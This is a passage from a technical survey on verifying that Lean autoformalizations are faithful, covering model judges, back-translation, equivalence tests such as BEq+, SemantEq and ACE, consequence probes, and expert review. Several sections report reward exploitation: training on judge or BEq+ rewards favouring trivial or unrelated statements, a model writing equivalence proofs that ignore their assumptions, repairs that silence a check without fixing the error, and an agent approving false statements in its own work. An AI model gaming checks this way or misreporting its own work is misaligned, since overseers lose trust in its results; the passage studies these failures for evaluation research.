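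A back-translator can also describe a faithful statement badly, and the judge will then reject it.

### One attempt or 128

Ospanov and colleagues compared this procedure's results with Lean experts' judgments. The table gives the share of problems in the original miniF2F test set rated correctly translated by each method.

| Autoformalizer | Attempts per problem | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
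| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the experts with one attempt and more lenient with 128. The researchers suggest that the judge is conservative when it sees one attempt and has more chances to hallucinate when it sees many. The second half of this explanation is enough. With 128 attempts, a problem counts as correctly translated if the judge accepts any of them, so a single mistake is enough. If the judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad ones is

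> 1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 98%.

The judge can be too strict with individual translations and still produce this result. Suppose that it accepts two thirds of the faithful translations and 3% of the others, which roughly fits the single-attempt figures for Kimina-Autoformalizer. The outcome for a problem then depends on how often the autoformalizer translates it faithfully:

| Faithful attempts | Chance that the judge accepts at least one of 128 | Chance that the first one it accepts is faithful |
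|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | 18% |
| 0% | 98% | 0% |

The judge is useful here because it raises the share of faithful translations from 10% to 71% in the second row. But its pass rate is close to 100% in every row, so that rate is almost useless as a measure of quality. The errors it accepts are concentrated in the problems that the autoformalizer translates worst.

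Real mistakes are not independent, because an autoformalizer tends to repeat itself. If 128 bad translations included only ten distinct ones, and the judge always gave the same verdict on identical translations, the chance of a wrong acceptance would be 26%.

For the 128-attempt figures, the experts checked only the first translation that compiled, which was not necessarily one that the judge had accepted. For some problems, the judge was presumably right to accept a later translation, so the gap between 97.5% and 62.7% probably overstates the judge's errors. It also makes sense that the experts' figures rose so little, because extra attempts could help only when the first did not compile.

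The same pressure arises when a judge serves as the reward for training an autoformalizer. Each training update also makes the errors that the judge accepts more frequent, so a mistake that appears once in 128 attempts early in training may appear in most attempts later. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy before training would have to measure it again on the trained model's output.

### Showing the judge the Lean code

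Other developers give the judge the problem and the Lean code together. In *KELPS*, which introduces a system that translates problems into three formal languages, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) dropped back-translation because it lost meaning and added errors of its own. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, grades each statement three times from 0 to 5, and a statement passes only if it gets at least two 5s.

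Voting reduces random mistakes. If a judge wrongly gave a bad statement a 5 in 20% of independent readings, it would give at least two 5s in three readings about 10% of the time. But a judge that treats Lean's subtraction of natural numbers as ordinary subtraction will probably miss the error in the Goldbach example all three times.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) combines a lenient prompt with a strict threshold. The prompt tells the judge not to be picky and to ignore the proof, but a statement counts as faithful only if it compiles and scores at least 9 out of 10.

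Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested a similar rule on 227 statements from university textbooks. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had to give a translation at least 9 points. For a random sample, Harmonic's Aristotle wrote the translations, and three people reviewed them without seeing the judges' grades. The rule matched the reviewers' majority verdict in 54 of 59 cases. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. LeanScorer, the faithfulness test from *Mathesis*, matched the majority verdict in 45.

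A second judge adds less protection than it would if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If two judges each accepted 3% of bad translations independently, both would accept only 0.09%, and the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 128 attempts would fall from 98% to 11%. In this study, however, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. If about 4% of those 1,309 are wrong, as in the human audits, both judges accepted more than 50 wrong translations, and Gemini caught at most 17. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

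#### Old judges and new translators

When GPT-5.2 translated the 227 statements in a single attempt, it accepted 21% of its own translations. It accepted 83% of those by each of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The team examined the 54 translations by the later models that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found real errors in only four.

A judge's rejections become less reliable as translations improve, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of unfaithful translations and 10% of faithful ones. If 40 out of 100 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 36 of them along with 6 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are right. If only 2 are unfaithful, it probably rejects both, along with about 10 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. A developer who used this judge to filter a strong autoformalizer's output would therefore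 discard more faithful statements than unfaithful ones.

The two reviewers of the 54 rejections were also language models. One was Claude Opus 5.5, which therefore assessed some of its own translations. The researchers had first checked this method on 69 rejections that people had labelled, and it agreed with the human labels at least as well as another person did. Lean proved that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent although the judge had graded them differently, so some of the judge's grades were certainly inconsistent.

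Human labels can also be wrong. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) describes a judge that matched Lean statements with passages of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. The judge reported 16 exact matches that were missing from the human labels, and a second look showed that 14 of them were correct.

### Research-level statements

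Judges do much worse on advanced mathematics. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on problems from postgraduate to research level. Each model judged each translation three times, and the majority of the nine votes decided the verdict. Two mathematicians reviewed the translations that compiled. Of the translations the panel accepted, 23.5% were faithful (its *precision*), and it accepted 9.3% of the faithful translations (its *recall*).

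These rates correspond to 242 translations, of which the mathematicians considered 43 faithful. The panel accepted 17, including only 4 of those 43. Its verdicts matched the mathematicians' on 190 translations, but rejecting every translation would have matched on 199.

On ProofNet, the panel's precision was 0.865 and its recall 0.889. This looks much better partly because most of the translations were faithful to begin with. The rates correspond to 90 translations, 18 of them unfaithful. The panel caught 8 of the 18 and wrongly rejected 8 of the other 72, so it was right about 72 translations in all, the same number as if it had accepted everything that compiled.

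One reason for the difference may be the amount of code. Reference solutions in ShadowBench have an average of 4.5 supporting declarations, such as definitions, while those in ProofNet have none. A judge has to notice a mistake in any of these declarations, because a theorem can look right and still depend on a wrong definition.

The choice of judge also matters on easier material. Che and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B on 1,487 labelled statements, and it judged 84.5% of them correctly. But on 143 textbook translations from the *Beyond Compilation* audit, it called 78 unfaithful and was right about only 40 of those. Adding the results of logical tests to its prompt did not improve its accuracy. When the researchers instead let a counterexample or a contradiction overrule the judge, seven verdicts changed, and five of the new verdicts matched the labels.

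### Asking where the error is

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't help anyone repair a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore asked models about one type of error at a time. Each prompt described the type, gave examples, and asked whether the statement had an error of that type. The 92 problems and six types of error made 552 questions.

GPT-5.2 flagged errors with a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.91, so it found about nine out of ten errors, but about three quarters of its flags were false alarms. Together with its accuracy of 54.6%, these rates imply about 320 flags, of which about 77 were right. The researchers designed the prompts to miss as few errors as possible and recommend using them to choose what a person should read.

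Performance varied greatly with the type of error. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Type of error | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Missing or extra conditions | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Quantifier or index | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Wrong domain | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Mistranslated content | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mistake in the original problem | 0.10 | 0.29 |

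Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the model put in the wrong category, since the boundaries between categories are not sharp. The 92 problems also came from places where people had already found errors, such as bug reports and corrected versions of benchmarks, so the scores might be different on an ordinary dataset.

Feng and colleagues set a more detailed task, called FaithAlign. The judge gets the problem, the Lean code, and the relevant definitions and conventions from the textbook. It must link each phrase of the problem to the corresponding part of the code and label each link faithful or unfaithful. If a phrase or a piece of code has no counterpart, the judge marks a link with one end empty. The statement is unfaithful if any link is unfaithful.

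GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. Its accuracy at judging whether a whole statement was faithful was 93.1%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When it missed a defect, it had usually failed to link the relevant passages, rather than linking them and choosing the wrong label.

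Finding one defect in a statement is enough to decide a reward of 0 or 1. But the statement may still be wrong after a maintainer corrects that defect, so the judge has to check it again after every repair.

#### When the text does not settle the question

Feng and colleagues also withheld the textbook's conventions. The faithfulness of some statements then became undecidable, because the Lean code matched one reasonable reading of the problem but not another. ProofNet's exercise about operators on a complex space has this ambiguity for anyone who doesn't know Axler's convention about F.

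There were 85 such items, and GPT-6 Astra labeled only 28.2% of them undecidable. For the rest, it assumed one reading and gave a definite verdict. When the researchers supplied the missing context, first for the reading that made the code faithful and then for the other, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. The model therefore rarely flagged a missing convention, even though it could apply one when it was supplied. Training sets often consist of single exercises without the surrounding chapter, so a judge that filters them will often guess at conventions and give verdicts that show no sign of doubt.

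### Similarity scores

A method that takes less computation converts the informal problem and the formal statement into lists of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between the two lists gives an alignment score. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu combined such a score with a search for forbidden axioms, a search for forbidden proof methods, and an attempt to find a counterexample.

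The auditors applied ProofGate to proofs that the developers of three provers had released. All 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed the standard axiom check. Eleven of Kimina-Prover's proofs failed a stricter check because they used `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. The auditors found that the miniF2F "proofs" released for Goedel-Prover-V2 were only the benchmark's statements with placeholders.

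The alignment score rated 15.2% of the miniF2F test problems in DeepSeek's release as misaligned. Yang and colleagues note that this is 1.2 percentage points below the 16.4% that experts found misaligned in *ReForm*. But similar overall rates don't show that the score and the experts flagged the same problems. Two unrelated lists of these sizes would share only about 2.5% of the test problems. The score's rate also depends on the threshold for "misaligned".

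More fundamentally, similarity may not measure faithfulness. Changing ≠ to = in Fermat's Last Theorem reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all of the text unchanged. A faithful translation may also share few words with the problem, especially if Mathlib has a general concept for what the problem spells out. A low score can still be a reason to read a statement, since the translator may have paired it with the wrong problem.

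### Round trips with repair

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) extends back-translation by one step. A model formalizes a text, translates the result back into English, and then formalizes that English text again. A program can compare the two formal versions exactly, so the method doesn't need a judge to decide whether two English texts match.

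In the Goldbach example, the second formalization might turn "p + q − n = 0" into `p + q = n`. The two formal versions would then disagree, exposing the error. But if the model copies the subtraction into Lean again, the versions would agree and the error would go unnoticed. An omitted condition in the first translation also goes unnoticed, since the back-translation and the second formalization will omit it too.

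If the versions disagree, a model decides which of the three translations first changed the meaning. It corrects that one, redoes the later ones, and repeats the comparison, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, not on mathematics. When Claude Opus 4.6 performed every step, the share of rules whose formal versions agreed rose from 44.7% to 85.3% for traffic and from 62.3% to 85.7% for wildlife.

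The formalizations may have improved less than these increases suggest. Claude blamed the first translation in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic and 32% for wildlife. In the other cases, the repair changed the back-translation or the second formalization and left the original formal version unchanged. This is reasonable if the original was correct. If the diagnosis was wrong, however, the repair removed the check's warning without fixing the error in the original.

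GPT-5.2 made a different mistake, blaming the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic and 97% for wildlife, mostly because the prompt told it to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Removing that instruction cut the share of first diagnoses that blamed the first translation from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife.

One of the researchers also compared 25 of Claude's formalizations with the original rules, without knowing the results of the check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. The sample is small, but it suggests that a disagreement between the two versions is often a false alarm.

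The method also requires a way to compare the formal versions. For the Texas rules, an automatic solver took less than a second per comparison and left only a few undecided. Lean statements, however, can involve any of Mathlib's definitions, and showing that two of them are equivalent requires a proof, which a program may fail to find.

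## Proving equivalence with a trusted statement

If somebody has already translated a problem correctly, a program can check a new translation against that trusted statement instead of against the English. The program tries to prove the new statement from the trusted one, then the trusted one from the new one. If both attempts succeed, the two statements are logically equivalent.

Proving equivalence with a trusted statement seems well suited to catching weakened statements. Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 4 follows immediately from the full theorem, but nobody can derive the full theorem from exponent 4 in a few lines. However, Lean accepts a proof that A implies B even if the proof never uses A.

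### Why unrestricted equivalence is empty

Suppose A and B can both be proved in Lean. A prover can then prove "if A, then B" by proving B and ignoring A, and the other direction works the same way. "A if and only if B" therefore has a proof whatever the two statements are about. *SemantEq* illustrates this with the facts that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, both of which now have formal proofs.

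When A is a theorem, "A if and only if B" is provable exactly when B is provable. The equivalence test then only asks whether B has a proof, which the formal reward already does. Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 4 would pass. A stronger prover makes the test worse, because it can find separate proofs for more unrelated pairs. (Any two statements that Lean can disprove are equivalent too.)

At the other extreme, a program could accept B only if Lean can turn it into A by unfolding definitions and calculating. That test rejects y + x = z as a version of x + y = z, yet it accepts 2 = 2 as a version of 1 + 1 = 2. A useful test has to allow some proofs of equivalence and forbid others.

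### BEq and BEq+

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), which tries to prove each of two statements from the other. For each direction, BEq adds the assumed statement to Lean as a theorem without a proof. It first tries `exact?`, a command that searches for a single known fact that settles the goal. If that fails, a language model attempts a proof using only eleven tactics. The proof must mention the assumed statement by name.

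Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed procedure, BEq+, which gives the same verdict every time and runs on an ordinary processor. To derive B from A, it tries three strategies in order:

1. It runs `exact?` and accepts the result only if the proof uses A.
2. It matches the conclusion of B with the conclusion of A, then tries to derive A's hypotheses from B's. For this it can use `exact?` and three tactics for propositional logic, simplification with arithmetic, and algebraic identities.
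3. It proves the conclusion of A as an intermediate claim and tries to get from there to B with simplification or `exact?`.

BEq+ accepts the pair if some strategy works in each direction. A rejection means only that the search failed.

Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, their set of 3,752 hand-labelled translations of ProofNet exercises. Each translation is paired with a reference statement, and 1,142 are labelled correct. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, so it was nearly always right when it accepted a translation but missed more than half of the correct ones. The first strategy alone had a precision of 100% and a recall of 30.9%. For the longest third of the reference statements, BEq+ accepted only 29.6% of the correct translations.

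BEq+ therefore underestimates an autoformalizer's accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, people judged 45.1% of GPT-4o's translations correct, but BEq+ accepted only 23.4%. BEq+ is better at comparing systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores correlated with accuracy as judged by people at 0.974, compared with 0.655 for the share of statements that compiled.

One of its false acceptances shows where the restriction fails. The exercise is about Gaussian integers, numbers m + ni with m and n whole. The reference states that if a whole number a divides a whole number b among the Gaussian integers, then a divides b among the whole numbers. The candidate states only that if a divides b, then a divides b. BEq+ matched the two conclusions, and Lean's simplifier then proved the substance of the exercise by itself.

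To test for this weakness, Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, such as n · 1 = n for natural numbers and s = s for strings of text. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them, depending on the prover. Autoformalizers rarely produce such pairs by accident, so BEq+'s precision on ProofNetVerif is still high. But if a model were trained with this test as its reward, as StepFun-Formalizer is with a similar test, it would be rewarded for producing them.

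### Restricting the steps of the proof

*SemantEq* lists permitted steps instead of tactics, and counts two statements as equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. A step may rearrange the logical parts of a statement, rewrite it with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Mathlib, change a variable, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping part of a conclusion. Weakening removes content, so no chain leads from the weakened statement back to the original unless something else restores that content.

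For example, one problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that the average of 90 trigonometric terms equals 1/tan 1°. The reference statement divides the whole sum by 90, while a candidate statement divides each term by 90. Two general equations about division are enough to turn one statement into the other, without using trigonometry or proving the identity.

The program that searches for such chains also checks each proof it finds. One check repeats the decisive step without the assumed statement and discards the proof if the step still works. On 100 non-equivalent pairs, the program accepted none and BEq+ accepted 54. The set includes all ten of BEq+'s known false acceptances from the benchmark's test portion and 50 pairs built to cause more, so this isn't BEq+'s usual error rate.

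The comparison on ordinary translations is closer. It covers 1,303 pairs from the test portion of ProofNetVerif, first with the published labels and then after *SemantEq* changed 102 of them from equivalent to non-equivalent.

| Labels | Test | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq | 242 | 0 | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 | 8 | 48.8% |
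| Revised | SemantEq | 242 | 0 | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 61.8% |

SemantEq accepts the same 242 pairs, so its 14-point rise in recall comes entirely from removing 102 pairs that it had missed. The team had reviewed most of those pairs because SemantEq missed them, so the recall under the published labels is the safer figure. Either way, SemantEq's main advantage over BEq+ is fewer false acceptances, and its advantage in recall is small.

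#### When a language model writes the proofs

Giving the search 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three pairs, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol write the equivalence proofs. When prompted only for proofs that compile, the model proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. A second program audited these proofs and rejected at least one direction for every such pair. When prompted for proofs that really use the assumed statement, the model wrote proofs that the audit certified for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search.

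One rejected proof concerns an exercise from Rudin. If x is a lower bound and y an upper bound of a nonempty set, then x ≤ y. The reference states this for partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable, and the candidate only for linear orders. The model still derived the reference from the candidate:

1. It took an element a of the set.
2. It applied the candidate to the two truth values, which are linearly ordered if false comes before true. The set was the single proposition "x ≤ a", with "true" as its lower bound and "x ≤ y" as its upper bound.
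3. The candidate then gives "true ≤ (x ≤ y)", which means that x ≤ y.

To justify step 2, the proof has to show that x ≤ a and that x ≤ a implies x ≤ y. These two facts already prove the exercise, so the candidate contributes nothing.

The team changed this pair's label to non-equivalent. But Rudin's ordered sets are linear, so the rejected candidate is closer to the book than the reference is. Although the label is correct for equivalence with the reference, it would be wrong if used to judge faithfulness to the book.

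A 1983 IMO problem about functions from the positive reals to themselves raises a similar doubt. The reference makes positivity part of the function's type, while the candidate uses real-valued functions and lists positivity among the conditions that characterize the solution. The team ruled the pair non-equivalent because the candidate also includes the claim that the solution, 1/x, is positive. That claim is trivial, so the difference would hardly affect a prover's reward.

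#### Comparing hypotheses and conclusions separately

Yu and colleagues use a different restriction. For statements with hypotheses, their program, ACE, must prove that the two statements' hypotheses are equivalent and, separately, that their conclusions are. For equations without hypotheses, it must prove that the left sides are equal and that the right sides are equal, possibly after reversing one equation. ACE can also report that a pair is inconclusive.

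With help from GPT-6 Astra, they reviewed the translations that ProofNetVerif labels correct, and agreed with 787 of the labels but disputed 340. The table gives the share of pairs that each test accepted. Every row except the first uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. LeanScorer, the model judge from *Mathesis*, compares the candidate with the English statement.

| Test | Upheld (787) | Disputed (340) | Labelled incorrect (2,236) |
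|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+, original version | 60.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with a language model | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| ACE | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| LeanScorer | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

With the stronger prover, BEq+ accepted more correct translations, but its false acceptances in the last column rose from 2 to 16. ACE certified 31.9% of the upheld pairs as inequivalent, so its certificate shows only that a pair fails ACE's definition. Some of the disputed pairs have harmless differences. For example, one reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n, and the candidate extends this to every odd integer.

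ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but its rule for equations has a serious gap. Suppose the reference states that some complicated expression equals 2, as in miniF2F's logarithm problem, and the candidate is 2 = 2. The right sides are equal, and proving the left sides equal means proving that the expression equals 2, which is the original theorem. A prover strong enough to solve the problem would therefore certify 2 = 2 as a correct translation.

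### Textbook statements without a reference

Most mathematics has no reference formalization, so Zhang and colleagues relied on their pair of model judges in *Beyond Compilation*. For each of eight systems, they measured the gap between the share of their 227 textbook statements that compiled and the share that also passed both judges. The gap ranged from 1.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.5 for the team's own agent, GPT-5.2 with access to Lean and search tools.

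A small gap can mean that a system rarely writes valid Lean. On its own, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Of the 149 additional statements that compiled, the judges rejected 67. The error messages helped the model write valid Lean but did not show whether the statement was still the right one.

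Three people reviewed all 67 of the full agent's translations that compiled but failed the judges, and found real errors in 54. Translation errors therefore account for at least 23.8 points of the agent's 29.5-point gap between compiling and passing the judges. For seven systems that translated each statement in one attempt, two language models reviewed the rejections and attributed 132 of 145 to the translation. Many of these errors were obvious, such as statements that concluded `True` or had contradictory hypotheses.

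Others depended on Lean's conventions. One exercise is to show that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses without containing the identity, and the translated statement is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation the full 10 points.

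The researchers also used BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs as equivalent, including 67 of the 137 that were written differently. Most of the other 70 are probably correct too, since people had confirmed about 96% of what the judges accepted. This is a practical way to extend a few human checks to more translations, but it leaves many correct ones undecided.

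### Comparing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a candidate formalization by checking what follows from it. A language model reads the English theorem and writes *probes*, statements that should or should not follow from it. An autoformalizer translates the probes, and Lean tries to settle each one within 30 seconds. For example, a theorem might state that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous. A candidate that omits "closed" would imply that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false.

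On the paper's own benchmark, the method caught 89.6% of the faulty statements with 3.0% false alarms, while a model judge caught 63.3%. The benchmark favours the method because the researchers made its faulty statements with the same kinds of change that the probes target. On 384 real machine translations, the method's verdicts matched those of experts more closely than the judge's did.

The paper defines faithfulness as provable equivalence with the formalizations that mathematicians would accept, so its definition has the same difficulty with unrestricted equivalence. One example is the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum, meaning that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement requires only that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can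 equal y. The paper rightly calls this version unfaithful. But Lean can prove both versions, which makes them provably equivalent, so the trivial one is faithful by the paper's definition.

Probes cannot reliably separate two provable statements either:

1. If a probe follows from the original theorem, the probe is true. "The candidate implies the probe" is then true as well, and Lean can't refute it.
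2. If a probe doesn't follow from the original theorem, the probe has no proof, since a provable probe would follow from anything. A provable candidate can't imply it, or the probe would have a proof after all.

With correctly labelled probes, a difference can appear only when Lean runs out of time. The paper predicts that a stronger prover would reduce false alarms, which is plausible, but it would also make the method miss more weakened statements. The method should work best on false candidates, because false consequences follow from them.

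The paper's example of an undetectable difference is a false statement of this kind, and the right probe would have exposed the error. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, and the candidate replaces groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the natural numbers under multiplication, sending 0 to 1 and every other number to 0. Only 0 goes to the identity, so the kernel is trivial, but 1 and 2 both go to 0, so the map isn't injective.

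ShadowBench replaces the single reference with several auxiliary statements, which a language model drafts and experts review. According to *SemantEq*, a candidate gets full credit if it implies each auxiliary statement and those statements together imply it. This allows more variety in wording, but again the implications are evidence of equivalence only if each proof has to use the statements it assumes.

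Another possible test is to replace the original theorem in a library with the candidate and recompile the later proofs that cite it. These proofs already exist, so no prover can search for a proof that avoids the candidate. If a later proof applies Fermat's Last Theorem to exponent 5, it breaks when the candidate covers only exponent 4. It can still compile when the candidate is the false version that allows zeros, because a statement that is too strong still implies the correct one. The test can therefore detect weakened statements but not false ones, and a harmless change in the order of the hypotheses can also break a proof. The test cannot be used on a benchmark exercise that no later theorem cites.

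### What the reference has to supply

A developer who wants to translate a million problems does not have a trusted reference statement for each one, and would have little need for the translations if those references existed. References are available for benchmarks and for large projects that formalize their main theorems before proving them. In those cases, someone can read the reference carefully once, and proofs of equivalence can extend that check to many other versions of the statement.

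The reference must also be faithful, and the audits of ProofNet found that many are not.

Two of the 102 labels that the *SemantEq* team changed show how a mistake in a reference can survive both human labelling and a formal comparison. Both labels belong to candidates for an exercise in James Munkres's topology textbook about the space of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. The candidates state that this space is not locally compact in the product topology, which is false because the space is compact in that topology. Human annotators had labelled both candidates correct, and BEq+ had accepted them as equivalent to the reference. Since Lean had derived a false statement from the reference, the reference must be false too.

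## Expert review of statements and definitions

An equivalence proof can extend one careful reading of a statement to many other versions, but somebody has to do that reading. The reader must know both the mathematics and Lean, and must judge what the code means rather than what the translator intended.

### What a reviewer does

A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, which settled a conjecture of Katalin Marton, makes a good example. Take a set A of binary strings of length n, and add strings digit by digit without carrying. Suppose the set of all sums of two elements of A is at most K times as large as A. Then there is a subgroup H, no larger than A, such that a limited number of shifted copies of H cover A. (The limit is a polynomial in K.)

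Someone reviewing a Lean version of this theorem would do four things:

1. **Read every definition that the statement depends on.** Mathlib's functions for counting a set as a natural number give 0 for an infinite set. That does no harm here, because there are only finitely many strings of length n, but the reviewer has to know the convention to be sure.
2. **Try edge cases.** If A is empty, the set of sums is empty too, so the hypothesis holds. But every subgroup contains the string of zeros, so no subgroup is as small as A. The statement is false unless it requires A to be nonempty.
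3. **Prove small consequences.** If A is itself a subgroup, the theorem should hold with K = 1 and H = A. If this easy case has no easy proof in Lean, the statement probably contains a mistake.
4. **Ask the author** wherever the source is unclear.

According to Browning and colleagues, the published theorem omits the word "nonempty". The omission wouldn't mislead any mathematician, so human readers easily overlook it.

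Reading the source before the code helps against this habit. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou et al., 2026) describes a tool in which a language model first breaks the English text into objects, hypotheses and claims, without seeing any Lean, and then tries to match each one to a piece of the code. If the text assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the code has only x > 0, then x < 1 is left unmatched. A human reviewer can follow the same steps by hand.

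### AnnalsChallenge

Browning's team, mostly at Imperial College London, carried out one of the most careful reviews on record. Their dataset, AnnalsChallenge, contains the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They spent ten months writing the formal statements by hand and did not include proofs.

They first rated all 207 papers from the period on a scale from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean. Of the 50 they formalized, 36 have the easiest rating, and none has either of the two hardest. When a statement needed a definition of general interest that Mathlib lacked, they added the definition to Mathlib. They kept a definition in their own files only if it was specific to one paper.

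After writing each statement, the team reviewed it for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. They put their questions to the papers' authors, twelve of whom they thank by name. One theorem omitted the condition that two of its sets be measurable, which its author confirmed he had intended. Another paper defined a constant as the "least" number with a certain property, although no such least number exists. The team changed it to "greatest", which matches another paper by the same author.

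When a printed theorem was wrong, the team formalized what its author presumably meant, so they judged faithfulness by the author's intention rather than the exact text.

Browning and colleagues then had AI models audit every file, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They gave the models the paper as well as the Lean code, and suggested testing special cases and looking for a short proof or disproof, which would point to a misformalization.

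| Result of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the formalization | 11 |

The team checked the findings and fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset.

Specialists had written and reviewed these statements, but 11 of the 50 (22%) were still wrong. The seven gaps in the papers matter just as much to a prover, because each made the theorem false. If the Lean versions copied these gaps, as seems likely, 18 statements needed a change.

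Most of the seven gaps involve edge cases, like the empty set in Marton's conjecture. One theorem fails for n = 2, and another may fail when a parameter T equals 1. An AI model that tests many small cases is well suited to finding such errors.

Nobody has reported another misformalization since the release. By 2 October 2026, provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are certainly not false. There is less evidence for the other ten.

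A project can estimate how many errors two independent reviewers both missed. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, the total number of errors is about *ab/c*. For example, reviewers who find 9 and 8 errors, with 6 in common, have together found 11 of an estimated 12. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

#### Errors that an AI reviewer missed

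In the statistical learning project described in *AI4SLT*, a person found the three false statements that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had approved when reviewing its own work. One of them needed a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), where N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set, but it assumed only that the set is totally bounded, meaning that N(ε) is always finite.

A small example shows why that isn't enough. In a space of M points, any two of them at distance 1.5, a ball of radius 1 contains only its own centre, so N(1) = M. A ball of radius 2 contains every point, so N(2) = 1. The ratio N(1)/N(2) is M, which can be arbitrarily large.

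Another of the three statements used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. The bound holds if the curve only falls, but this curve did not.

*AI4SLT* describes a successful proof of a false statement as the most dangerous failure in the project. These three cases were less dangerous because the agent never completed a proof, and could not have done so in a sound system. They wasted time in a project that took about 500 hours of supervised work. It is still sensible for a person to review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

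The AnnalsChallenge auditors were newer models and were reading other people's statements. Either difference could explain why they did better than an agent checking its own work.

### How often experts disagree

Chen and colleagues found their error rates for miniF2F and ProofNet while experts were labelling statements for ConsistencyCheck, a test of model judges. The test has 859 items, each with a problem, a formal statement and a verdict on whether the two are consistent.

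Zhao and colleagues re-examined 300 of these items, half labelled consistent and half inconsistent. They applied a stricter rule, under which a formal statement must restate the text, apart from conversions that a reader can see at a glance. None of the "inconsistent" labels changed. The 150 statements labelled consistent divided as follows:

| Result of the second examination | Statements |
|---|---|
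| Restates the text | 94 |
| Equivalent to the text, but only by an argument | 36 |
| Depends on a reading or assumption that the text does not state | 12 |
| Not equivalent to the text | 8 |

The eight in the last row, about 5%, look like plain mistakes by the experts. One exercise is about permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and whose product στ is the identity. The Lean version instead requires each element to be moved by exactly one of the two. If στ is the identity, then τ is the inverse of σ and moves the same elements, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the statement the experts approved is vacuous.

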